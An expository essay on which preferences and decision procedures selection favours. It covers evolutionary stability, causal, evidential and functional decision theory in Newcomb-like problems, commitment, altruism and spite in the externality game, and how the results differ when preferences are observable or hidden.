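# Which preferences and decision procedures does selection favour?

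## How selection acts on preferences and decision procedures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its rival schools agree about most everyday choices but disagree about problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice, or in which the choice is correlated with some other fact without causing it. One way to judge between the schools is to give some agents one rule and some agents another, and compare what they end up with.

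No decision theory beats all others in every setting, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) grant in *Functional Decision Theory*, which sets out one of the newer theories. They describe a deliberately silly rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems but wins wherever a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. Ranking theories by average performance therefore requires a problem distribution, which specifies how often an agent meets each kind of decision problem. Two people who assume different distributions can rank the same theories in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

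Selection is one possible source of the distribution. Reproduction, training and market competition all make some kinds of agent more common and others rarer, depending on how well they handle the problems they meet. Since the late 1980s, economists have studied which preferences such a process favours. They disagree about whether it favours visible commitments, agents who pursue only their own payoff, or outcomes that are best for both parties. Their models can also be used to study which decision procedures selection favours.

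### From preferences to the next population

An agent's fitness is the objective payoff that determines whether its type spreads or shrinks in a population. Its subjective preferences are the utility function it acts on. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, Alger (2022) writes w(x, y) for the fitness of an agent that uses strategy x against an opponent that uses strategy y, and u(x, y) for the value the agent attaches to that pair of strategies. An agent for which u and w coincide is an own-payoff maximiser. The two functions can differ, since an agent may care about its opponent's welfare or take pleasure in its opponent's losses, but w alone determines the rate at which the agent reproduces.

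Fitness can be cultural as well as biological. Alger and Weibull (2018) point out in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that when types are transmitted culturally, fitness is the ability to produce cultural offspring, and that economists mostly use material payoff as a proxy for either kind of fitness.

An agent inherits a utility function. When it meets an opponent, it chooses the strategy that maximises that function, given what it expects the opponent to do. The two strategies together determine both agents' fitness. Utility functions that give their holders above-average fitness then become more common in the next population. Preferences affect their own spread only through behaviour, which is why economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Güth and Yaari proposed it in 1992, and Güth and Kliemt named it in 1998.

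An older kind of model, from the evolutionary game theory that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the early 1970s, leaves preferences out. Each agent carries a fixed strategy, and selection acts on the strategies directly. Alger finds this hard to reconcile with human life, in which people meet many kinds of interaction, understand the situation they are in, and choose. The choice of model also affects the results, because an agent in the basic strategy model plays the same way whoever it meets, while an agent with preferences can change its play when its opponent, or its information about the opponent, changes.

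Preference models usually assume that behaviour adapts faster than preferences do, so agents settle into an equilibrium for the current mix of types before selection changes that mix. This is a strong assumption, and Alger remarks that researchers who adopt it do not necessarily believe that people play equilibria in real life, but treat it as a useful first approach.

### Equilibrium and stability

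The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint success. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each entry is the fitness of the agent whose choice labels the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 10 | 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent would prefer to switch alone. If the agents have utility functions u and v, the pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium when u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) for every alternative x′, and v(y, x) ≥ v(y′, x) for every alternative y′. The equilibrium is strict when either agent would lose utility by switching alone, so that both inequalities hold with > in place of ≥. These are the utility functions on which the agents act, and they may differ from fitness.

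In the game above, mutual defection is the only equilibrium between two own-payoff maximisers. It is strict, since an agent who switches to cooperation alone drops from 4 to 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent who defects alone rises from 7 to 10. But it is the efficient outcome, meaning the one with the highest fitness when both agents use the same strategy. Randomising does not improve on it, because if both cooperate with probability q, each has an expected fitness of 4 + 3q, which reaches its maximum of 7 at q = 1.

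Suppose nearly everyone in a population uses strategy x, a small share ε uses y, and agents meet in random pairs. An agent using x then averages (1 − ε)·w(x, x) + ε·w(x, y), while one using y averages (1 − ε)·w(y, x) + ε·w(y, y). Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, the first average is higher whenever ε is small enough.

Because newcomers are rare, each average depends almost entirely on its first term. Strategy x is stable against y if w(x, x) > w(y, x). If these are equal, x is stable against y only if w(x, y) > w(y, y), meaning that x does better against newcomers than they do against one another. If we treat fitness as utility, a stable strategy therefore always forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, and a strict Nash equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy is always stable. A Nash equilibrium that is not strict may fail the second condition,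 w(x, y) > w(y, y).

If a share ε of a population cooperates and the rest defect, defectors earn 4 + 6ε on average and cooperators earn 1 + 6ε, so defectors earn 3 more whatever ε is. Defection is therefore stable, and defectors can invade a population of cooperators because they earn 10 where cooperators earn 7. Alger observes that a population playing a stable strategy looks as if its members were maximising their own payoffs, even when they follow a fixed programme and have no preferences.

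If agents can see each other's preferences, a resident can play differently against a newcomer than against another resident. Suppose that two residents play r against each other, but that when a resident meets a newcomer, the resident plays s and the newcomer plays m. Rare newcomers then fail if w(r, r) > w(m, s) and invade if w(r, r) < w(m, s). In the strategy model, w(m, r) would replace w(m, s), because a resident with a fixed strategy plays r against everybody. Much of the economists' disagreement depends on whether residents can adjust their play in this way. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, find that stable outcomes must be efficient when agents observe preferences and must be Nash equilibria of the fitness game when they do not.

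A pair of types may also have several equilibria. Alger and Weibull call a utility function stable only if its holders do strictly better than rare newcomers in every equilibrium, and unstable if some newcomer, whenever it is rare enough, does better than them in at least one. Some utility functions are therefore neither stable nor unstable.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision procedures

In the models above, agents differ in what they want but not in how they choose. A decision procedure is the rule an agent uses to turn beliefs and preferences into a choice. Philosophers have mostly compared these procedures using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969.

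An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she is right 99% of the time.

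Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the boxes are already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. Formally, the agent maximises E(V | do(act = a)), where V is utility and "do" means setting the act by intervention, so that only its effects change with it.

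An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. This is the act a that maximises the ordinary conditional expectation E(V | act = a). Taking one box gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Taking both gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

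Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, contrast this with asking which physical action would have the best results. The formula is like CDT's, but the intervention is on the procedure's output: E(V | do(output = a)). The predictor's model of the agent gives the same output as the agent, apart from errors, so the contents of the box depend on that output. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so an FDT agent takes one.

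EDT and FDT recommend different actions where a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT in its standard form abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while CDT and FDT smoke. Some evidential theorists have defended versions of EDT that smoke, but these versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Only FDT pays in Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded agent only if she judges that the agent will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, an agent following CDT or EDT sees no gain in paying, so a driver who can foresee this leaves the agent in the desert.

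| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

A problem is Newcomb-like if its payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice or on a correlation with it. In other problems, where everything that varies with the act is caused by the act, the three procedures give the same answer. Selection could then separate them only through Newcomb-like problems, so it matters how often those problems occur.

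Each of the three is open to dispute. FDT needs to know which features of the world depend on the output of a procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working this out. Defenders of CDT say that one-boxers end up richer because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to take only one when the time comes. Someone who holds this view could accept that selection favours one-boxers but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. The same issue comes up in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong. One side insists that decision theories are about sensible decisions, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. The other objects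 that this wins the argument by definition.

### Actions, preferences or procedures

Selection might act on an agent's actions, the preferences behind them, or the procedure that connects beliefs and preferences to actions. The prisoner's dilemma shows why it is useful to distinguish these.

If two own-payoff maximisers know they are exact copies of each other and both follow CDT, each reasons that its choice cannot affect the other's, defects, and earns 4. If both follow EDT or FDT, each cooperates and earns 7. Their preferences are the same in every case, so the difference of 3 comes entirely from the procedure.

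A CDT agent will also cooperate if it values its opponent's fitness as highly as its own. It then values mutual cooperation at 14 and exploiting a cooperator at 11. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 11 and defecting at 8. It therefore cooperates whatever its opponent does, and two such agents earn 7 each. If these altruists meet only each other, and evidential own-payoff maximisers meet only their copies, both types cooperate and have the same fitness, so selection favours neither. Against known defectors, the altruist still cooperates and gets 1, while the own-payoff maximiser defects and gets 4.

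The economists' models hold the decision procedure constant and implicitly assume CDT. Their definition of Nash equilibrium compares x with each alternative x′ while holding the opponent's y fixed, which is how an agent following CDT compares its options. Results about which preferences survive among such agents may not apply to agents who treat an opponent's choice as evidence, or as another output of their own decision procedure.

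### When the problem depends on the agent

In some problems, an agent's fitness depends on its own choice but not on what others do. Alger and Weibull note that own-payoff maximisers are then stable against every type that behaves differently, provided the maximisers perceive the situation without error. In such problems, one could specify the distribution before introducing any agents.

When individuals interact, the fitness a preference earns depends on the other party's preferences and on whether the other party can see that preference. In an example of Alger's, two people fish the same lake, and effort x against effort y brings fitness (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's fishing lowers the return on the other's. Two own-payoff maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose instead that one of the two is spiteful, with a utility equal to its own fitness minus half of the other's.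 If the own-payoff maximiser can see this, the spiteful agent raises its effort to about 4.52, the maximiser cuts back to about 3.87, and the spiteful agent earns about 16.02. If the maximiser cannot see the spite and stays at 4, the spiteful agent chooses 4.5 and earns 15.75. Two spiteful agents who recognise each other each choose about 4.44 and earn about 14.81.

Predictors have a similar effect. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor nearly always leaves the opaque box empty for an agent disposed to take both boxes and nearly always fills it for an agent disposed to take only that one. The make-up of the population also matters. Under random matching, a type that makes up 1% of a large population meets its own kind in 1% of its encounters, so it rarely faces dilemmas with copies of itself until it has spread.

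An agent's type can even determine whether it faces a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who can predict her victims perfectly. She demands $1,000 to stop a disclosure that would cost the victim $1,000,000, but she only writes to those she predicts will pay. Agents following CDT or EDT would pay after receiving the letter, so she sends it to them. An agent following FDT would refuse, so it never receives one. Counting blackmail letters in a population of payers would therefore overestimate how often the first refuser to appear among them would be blackmailed.

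## The view that selection favours visible commitments

An agent can sometimes do better by making itself unable to act in its own interest later. Suppose two agents have ten units of food to divide. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about its own payoff accepts a single unit, because one is better than none, so a proposer that knows this offers one. If the responder hates unfair offers so much that it would reject anything below four, a proposer that knows this offers four. The responder would lose three units by rejecting an offer of three, but it never has to do so because the proposer doesn't make that offer.

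The economist Thomas Schelling described the strategic advantage of commitment in 1960. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces to him the idea that players can gain from pursuing something other than their own payoff. An agent's commitment effect is the gain it gets because others know its preferences and change their behaviour in response. Under selection, nobody has to plan the commitment. An agent born with a hatred of unfair offers gets four units where its rivals get one, and it leaves more offspring whether or not it understands why.

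### A conscience that others can detect

An agent never has to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to carry out a promise. Suppose that an investor can keep her money, which leaves her and a potential partner with a fitness of 1 each, or hand it over to him. If he repays her, both end up with 2. If he runs off with the money, he gets 3 and she gets 0. An own-payoff maximiser would run off, so an investor who can tell what he is like keeps her money, and he gets 1. A partner who would lose more than 1 unit of utility to guilt if he ran off repays her, so she invests, and he gets 2. The guilt lowers his utility from cheating but not his fitness. Guilt-prone partners will therefore spread if investors can recognise them.

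Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. The driver would rescue even an agent that follows CDT if the driver could see that it disliked breaking promises enough to pay once it reached the city. Preferences that others can see can therefore bring some of the same benefits as a decision procedure such as FDT.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, suggests how people might detect a conscience in others. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being a known blusher is a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, people face problems they can solve only by committing themselves to actions that will look unattractive later, and their tastes develop according to how well they help solve these problems.

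In 1992, Güth and Yaari made a similar case for reciprocity, a disposition to repay good treatment and punish bad. According to Alger and Weibull, the model was a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and reciprocity became evolutionarily stable. In 1998, Güth and Kliemt showed that trustworthiness can also be stable if others can observe it.

One objection is that somebody who could blush at will would win the investor's trust and still take the 3 units. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, describe Frank's answer that a blush is part of an automatic physical reaction, and that a mutant with conscious control over such reactions would respond more slowly to predators and enemies. This disadvantage protects honest blushers only if the slower reactions reduce the mutant's fitness by more than cheating raises it,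 and the blush example does not establish that they do.

### Altruism in the externality game

In these examples, an agent either has the useful disposition or lacks it. To find out how strong a disposition selection favours, economists have used a game that Bester and Güth published in 1998. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call it the externality game. Two agents, i and j, choose efforts a_i and a_j at the same time, and the fitness of agent i is

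w_i = a_i(k·a_j + m − a_i).

The positive number m sets the basic return on effort. Each agent's effort makes the other's more productive if k is positive, as between business partners, and less productive if k is negative. Alger's example of two people fishing the same lake is this game with k = −0.5 and m = 10.

Agent i acts on the utility function

u_i = w_i + α_i·w_j.

Agent i maximises only its own payoff if α_i = 0, is altruistic if α_i is positive, and is spiteful if α_i is negative. Both agents know both values of α and play the resulting Nash equilibrium.

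To find i's best response to a given a_j, we set the derivative of u_i with respect to a_i to zero:

m + k·a_j − 2a_i + α_i·k·a_j = 0, so a_i = [m + k(1 + α_i)a_j]/2.

For positive k, an altruist works harder than an own-payoff maximiser would against the same opponent. The opponent then also works harder, by k(1 + α_j)/2 for each extra unit of i's effort. Solving the two best responses together gives the equilibrium effort:

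a_i = m[2 + k(1 + α_i)] / [4 − k²(1 + α_i)(1 + α_j)].

Now suppose that we could choose α_i to give agent i as much fitness as possible. A change in α_i changes i's effort, and j adjusts along its own best-response line. Agent i's fitness is therefore highest where

m + k·a_j − 2a_i + a_i·k·[k(1 + α_j)/2] = 0.

The last term is what i gains from j's adjustment. Agent i ignores this gain when it chooses, because it treats a_j as fixed, but its concern for j puts the term α_i·k·a_j in the same place. The altruism has exactly the right strength when the two terms are equal, so that α_i·a_j = a_i·k(1 + α_j)/2. If everyone in the population has the same α, efforts are equal too, and the condition reduces to α = k(1 + α)/2. This gives

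α = k/(2 − k).

DiGiovanni et al. credit Possajennikov with showing in 2000 that this is the only evolutionarily stable value of α in the game for k from −2 up to 1, except k = 0, where there is no interaction. Bester and Güth had considered altruism but not spite, so they concluded that own-payoff maximisers were stable for negative k.

With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the stable α is 1/3. Two altruists with this α each choose an effort of 0.75, while two own-payoff maximisers each choose about 0.67. In a mixed pair, the altruist chooses about 0.73 and the maximiser about 0.68. Each entry below is the fitness of the agent whose type labels the row.

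| k = 0.5 | Opponent altruistic | Opponent own-payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist (α = 1/3)** | 0.469 | 0.446 |
| **Own-payoff maximiser** | 0.465 | 0.444 |

A rare altruist in a population of own-payoff maximisers nearly always meets a maximiser and earns 0.446. The maximisers nearly always meet each other and earn 0.444, so altruists spread. Once altruists are the majority, they earn 0.469 against each other, and a rare own-payoff maximiser cannot invade because it earns only 0.465 against them. Altruists earn more than maximisers against either type of opponent, so their average payoff is higher at every mix of the two types.

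In a mixed pair, the altruist still earns less than the own-payoff maximiser, 0.446 against 0.465. This does not stop altruism from spreading, because selection depends on each type's average payoff across the whole population. While altruists are rare, few own-payoff maximisers are paired with one, so the 0.465 raises their average only slightly.

Stronger altruism would be better for everyone but is not stable. Two agents with α = 1, who care about each other as much as about themselves, reach the efficient outcome of 0.5 each. But an agent with α = 1/3 who enters a population of such agents earns 0.52, because its partners work very hard and it works less. An agent with α = 1 who enters a population with α = 1/3 earns 0.45, less than the residents' 0.469.

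Altruism could also build up in steps. Against own-payoff maximisers, the most profitable α is about 0.26. If the whole population had that value, the most profitable α would be about 0.32, and if everyone had 0.32, it would be about 0.33. But the first altruist with α = 1/3 earns only 0.4% more than the residents, so even a slight loss of payoff from displaying its preferences could cancel the gain.

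### Spite in the same game

With k = −1 and m = 1, fitness becomes a_i(1 − a_i − a_j), which is a firm's profit in the textbook model of two firms selling the same product with no production costs. Each firm chooses how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and profit is output times price. The stable α is now −1/3, so selection favours managers who would give up some profit to reduce a rival's.

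| k = −1 | Opponent spiteful | Opponent own-payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Spiteful (α = −1/3)** | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| **Own-payoff maximiser** | 0.090 | 0.111 |

When a spiteful firm meets an own-payoff maximiser, the spiteful firm produces 0.4, and the maximiser cuts its output from 0.33 to 0.3 to keep the price from falling further. The spiteful firm earns 0.120, more than the 0.111 that own-payoff maximisers earn against each other, so spite invades. A lone own-payoff maximiser among spiteful firms earns 0.090, less than the 0.094 that spiteful firms earn against each other, so it cannot invade.

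Yet once the population has become spiteful, each firm earns 0.094, about 16% less than the 0.111 firms earned before. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because a spiteful firm earns more than an own-payoff maximiser against either kind of opponent, but two spiteful firms earn less than two own-payoff maximisers. Selection for commitment therefore need not help the population. In this case it helps customers, since two spiteful firms produce 0.75 in total and the price falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

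Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters, though only selfish preferences are stable when agents cannot observe each other's preferences. In the fishing example, the spiteful newcomer with α = −0.5 could invade a population of own-payoff maximisers, but that much spite is not stable. If everyone had α = −0.5, a single own-payoff maximiser would earn 14.98 against the residents' 14.81. The stable value for that lake is α = −0.2.

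A firm with α = −1 in the two-firm market maximises the difference between its own profit and its rival's. It produces 0.5 whatever the rival does. Against an own-payoff maximiser, which responds by producing 0.25, it earns 0.125, the most that any firm could get from such an opponent. But two firms with α = −1 push the price to zero and earn nothing, so a commitment to be aggressive is profitable only while most opponents give way.

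### Why small distortions pay in most smooth games

Economists have often used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that competition drives out firms that do not. The two-firm market is a counterexample, because profit-maximisers do worse there than rivals with another goal. A defender of the assumption could reply that economists chose this game, and this kind of spite, to get the result.

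In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues answer this objection with a general theorem. In their model, an agent's utility is its fitness plus a distortion B(a_i, a_j, τ), where τ measures the degree of the distortion and can be positive or negative. At τ = 0 there is no distortion, and the agent maximises its own payoff. One family of distortions, B = τ·w_j, represents altruism and spite, and another represents a concern for social status.

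They prove two results for almost every combination of a game and a family of distortions. First, against an own-payoff maximiser, some nonzero degree of distortion earns an agent more fitness than no distortion would. Second, if every degree of distortion is present at the start and types with higher average fitness always grow faster, the population never converges on own-payoff maximisers.

The proof rests on how an agent's equilibrium fitness changes as τ moves away from zero:

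dw_i/dτ = (∂w_i/∂a_i)·(da_i/dτ) + (∂w_i/∂a_j)·(da_j/dτ).

The first term is the direct effect of the agent's own change in behaviour. It is zero because an own-payoff maximiser already chooses the a_i that maximises w_i, so ∂w_i/∂a_i is zero. The second term is the commitment effect. It is zero only if the opponent does not respond or the response does not affect w_i, and in almost every game neither is true. A small τ with the same sign as the commitment effect therefore raises w_i.

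The externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1 shows how the two effects grow. The figures below are for an altruist facing an own-payoff maximiser, compared with the 0.444 that an own-payoff maximiser would earn in the altruist's place.

| α | Gain from the opponent's extra effort | Cost of the altruist's own excess effort | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00149 | 0.00028 | +0.00121 |
| 1/3 | 0.00507 | 0.00323 | +0.00184 |
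| 0.6 | 0.00931 | 0.01085 | −0.00154 |

As α rises from 0.1 to 1/3, the gain grows by a factor of about 3.4 and the loss by a factor of about 11. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion, so it is negligible when the distortion is small but exceeds the gain when the distortion is large enough.

The second result follows by contradiction. Suppose the population converged on τ = 0. Nearly every opponent would then be an own-payoff maximiser, against whom some small nonzero τ earns more than τ = 0 does. Agents with that τ would multiply faster than the own-payoff maximisers, so the population could not converge on τ = 0.

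The theorem also applies to delegation. An owner can hire a delegate whose preferences differ from her own, for instance a manager who cares about beating a competitor. In almost every game that the theorem covers, some such delegate would earn the owner more than one who shared her preferences, as long as the other side knows what the delegate wants.

"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume among all games with the required mathematical form, much as a line takes up no area on a page. An externality game with k exactly 0 is an exception, but it stops being one if k changes even slightly. The games that people or machines actually play need not be a random draw from this collection, so interactions with no strategic effect could still be common in practice.

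The required form also excludes many familiar games. Actions must vary continuously, payoffs must be smooth, and the equilibrium must not lie at the edge of the range of possible actions. Each equilibrium must be locally unique, with no others arbitrarily close to it. Infinitely repeated games usually fail this condition, because they have so many equilibria that a small change in preferences does not determine which one the players move to. The main theorem also assumes that the players observe each other's preferences perfectly.

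The prisoner's dilemma of the previous section has only two actions, and altruism does not raise an agent's payoff in it. Against a cooperator, an agent with altruism α values cooperating at 7 + 7α and defecting at 10 + α. Against a defector, the values are 1 + 10α and 4 + 4α. In both cases it prefers to defect if α is below 1/2 and to cooperate if α is above 1/2. An agent with α below 1/2 therefore earns the same as an own-payoff maximiser. An agent with α above 1/2 cooperates, but an own-payoff maximiser still defects against it, so the altruist earns 1 instead of 4. Altruism has no commitment effect here because the opponent would defect whatever it learned about the altruist.

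Unconditional altruism fails here, but other preferences can still displace own-payoff maximisers in this game. Mutual defection is inefficient, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an outcome must be efficient to be stable when agents observe each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull conclude in their survey that when agents know each other's preferences, selection destabilises own-payoff maximisers in virtually all games.

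### Which preferences replace own-payoff maximisation?

A population that never converges on own-payoff maximisers might settle on some other preference, or it might keep changing. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues give conditions under which it settles on a single type. They imagine a game in which each player chooses a type and receives the fitness that the type earns in equilibrium. They discard every type that does worse than some other type against all opponents, then repeat this with the types that remain. If only one type is left, the population converges on it from any starting mix that includes every type.

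For the externality game with α anywhere from −1 to 1, they prove convergence to k/(2 − k) for any nonzero k between −0.4 and 0.5. This result is stronger than evolutionary stability, but it does not cover the two-firm market, where k = −1. There, the most profitable α is −1 against own-payoff maximisers (α = 0), and 0 against firms with α = −1. Since each value is the best reply to the other, the procedure can never discard either. A population with α = −1/3 is stable in that market, but the theorem does not show that selection would lead there.

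When their conditions hold, a simple rule predicts the direction of the distortion. The sign of the surviving τ is the product of three signs:

- whether a higher action by the opponent helps the agent or harms it;
- whether a higher action by one player makes the other want to raise or lower its own;
- whether a higher τ makes the agent want to raise or lower its action.

In the externality game, the first two signs both match the sign of k. For altruism the third does too, because working harder helps the opponent only when k is positive. The product of the three therefore has the same sign as k, so selection produces altruism among partners, where k is positive, and spite among rivals, where k is negative.

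The same rule gives a different result if agents vary in their beliefs about the world instead of their concern for others. Suppose that each agent acts as if the basic return on effort were m + τ, so that a positive τ represents overconfidence. A higher τ then always makes the agent work harder, whatever the sign of k, and the product is positive for partners and rivals alike. For k between −1 and 1, Heifetz and his co-authors show that the population converges on

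τ = k²m/(4 − 2k − k²).

With k = 0.5 and m = 1, τ is about 0.09, so agents overestimate the basic return by about 9%. Overconfident partners earn 0.463 each, while realists would earn 0.444. With k = −0.5, τ is about 0.05, and overconfident rivals earn 0.155 each, while realists would earn 0.160. Heifetz and his co-authors suggest that such selection could help explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. In their model, such a bias could survive, but many other mechanisms could produce it.

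The preference that emerges therefore depends on which distortions the modeller allows. In one game with k = 0.5, selection favours altruists if only α can vary and overconfident agents if only beliefs can vary. If both can vary, selection may be unable to separate them. An agent with τ = 0.125 and no concern for others would choose an effort of 0.75 against both altruists with α = 1/3 and its own kind. The altruists would also choose 0.75 against it, so both types would earn 0.469 in every pairing. An agent that always chose 0.75 would do equally well. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that altruism and spite are no longer uniquely stable once such fixed-action agents can enter.

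## The view that hidden preferences leave own-payoff maximisers

In the food-division example, the responder that hates unfair offers gets four units only because the proposer knows about its hatred. Suppose instead that the proposer cannot tell responders apart, and that nearly all of them accept any offer. The proposer then offers everyone one unit. The rare responder that rejects this offer gets nothing while its rivals get one unit each, so its hatred of unfairness now only lowers its payoff.

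### What a hidden preference costs

In the externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1, altruists with α = 1/3 each choose an effort of 0.75 and earn 0.469. If an own-payoff maximiser enters this population and the altruists can't recognise it, they keep choosing 0.75, because nearly everyone they meet is an altruist. Its best response is (1 + 0.5 × 0.75)/2 = 0.6875, which earns it 0.473, so it spreads. If the altruists could recognise it, they would choose a lower effort when matched with it, and it would earn only 0.465, less than the 0.469 that altruists earn with each other.

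The same reversal occurs for altruists who enter a population of maximisers, and for spiteful firms in the two-firm market, where k = −1.

| Rare newcomer | Residents | Residents earn | Newcomer earns if seen | Newcomer earns if unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist (α = 1/3) | own-payoff maximisers | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| Own-payoff maximiser | altruists | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.473 |
| Spiteful firm (α = −1/3) | own-payoff maximisers | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
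| Own-payoff maximiser | spiteful firms | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.098 |

If agents meet at random and nobody can see anybody else's type, all types face the same mix of opponents' actions. An own-payoff maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected fitness against that mix, so no other type can earn more. In the externality game, an agent's fitness falls by the square of the distance between its effort and the most profitable effort. If the average effort in the population is ā, hidden altruists with α = 1/3 put in ā/12 more effort than the maximisers, so they earn ā²/144 less. The altruists earn less whatever the proportions of the two types, so the maximisers eventually take over.

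Whether the population benefits depends on the game. Business partners end up earning less than the altruists did, while rival firms end up earning more than the spiteful firms did.

### The theorems of 2001

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the population divides into subgroups whose members interact, and types with higher average fitness grow faster. If agents cannot observe each other's types and there are many subgroups, own-payoff maximisers are locally stable (they recover from a small invasion) in essentially any standard environment. In a large set of environments they are also globally stable, so they take over from other starting mixes.

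The number of subgroups matters because selection depends on relative success. Suppose only two firms exist and one is secretly spiteful, with α = −1/3. The other expects an ordinary profit-maximiser and produces 0.333. The spiteful firm produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, slightly less than the 0.111 it could have earned. But its extra output lowers the price, so its rival earns even less, 0.093. In a larger population, most competitors never meet the spiteful firm, so its extra output doesn't reduce their profits. If all the others produce 0.333, the spiteful firm stays ahead of their average in a population of up to six firms and falls behind in a population of eight or more.

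The other 2001 theorem, by Ely and Yilankaya, is about outcomes. As Gamba (2011) summarises it in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, when agents meet in random pairs and cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable distribution of preferences can only produce Nash equilibria of the fitness game. If it produced anything else, some strategy would earn more than the residents earn against the population's current play. An own-payoff maximiser would use that strategy and spread, because the residents would not notice the newcomer and adjust their play.

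Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later found that stability still requires Nash play when agents can observe each other's preferences to a small degree. They also proved a partial converse, that any strict Nash equilibrium of the fitness game in which both agents use the same strategy can be stable. A population can therefore remain stuck in a bad equilibrium. Alger and Weibull's example is a coordination game in which two agents get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population that plays b, a rare newcomer that always plays a gets nothing from almost everyone it meets.

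These theorems constrain behaviour more tightly than they constrain preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that enjoys defecting earns the same as an own-payoff maximiser. Alger and Weibull therefore claim only that own-payoff maximisers are stable against types that behave differently from them. But if exploiting a cooperator yielded 6 instead of 10, an own-payoff maximiser would earn 7 by cooperating with anyone it expected to cooperate, while the agent that enjoys defecting might still defect and earn 6. So the more varied the problems, the harder it is for any other preference to match own-payoff maximisation in all of them.

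Gamba quotes the economist Larry Samuelson, who wrote in 2001 that the theorems showed that the indirect evolutionary approach depends on observable preferences. Samuelson thought the approach could meet this challenge only if its models explained when preferences become observable.

### When like meets like

The argument for own-payoff maximisers also assumes that every type meets the same mix of opponents. Alger and Weibull find it hard to think of a real society where this is true. People interact mostly with others who live nearby, speak their language or belong to their family. If a new inherited preference appears in one person, some of its carriers in the next generation will be siblings, and some in the generation after that will be cousins. These relatives may meet often without knowing that they share the preference.

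Assortativity (σ) measures how much more likely agents are to meet their own type than under random matching. With two types, cooperators and defectors, σ is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, a cooperator meets another with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − σ)x. At σ = 0 both probabilities equal x, and at σ = 1 agents meet only their own type. For interactions between siblings, σ is typically 1/2.

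In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, both types earn 6 more against a cooperator than against a defector. Their average fitnesses are therefore

cooperators: 1 + 6[σ + (1 − σ)x]

defectors: 4 + 6(1 − σ)x.

The difference is 6σ − 3, so cooperators gain on defectors exactly when σ exceeds 1/2. This does not depend on the cooperators' share x, so above that threshold they can invade when rare and spread until they have taken over. The biologist William Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives has the same form. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3 and raises its opponent's by 6, so selection favours it when σ × 6 exceeds 3.

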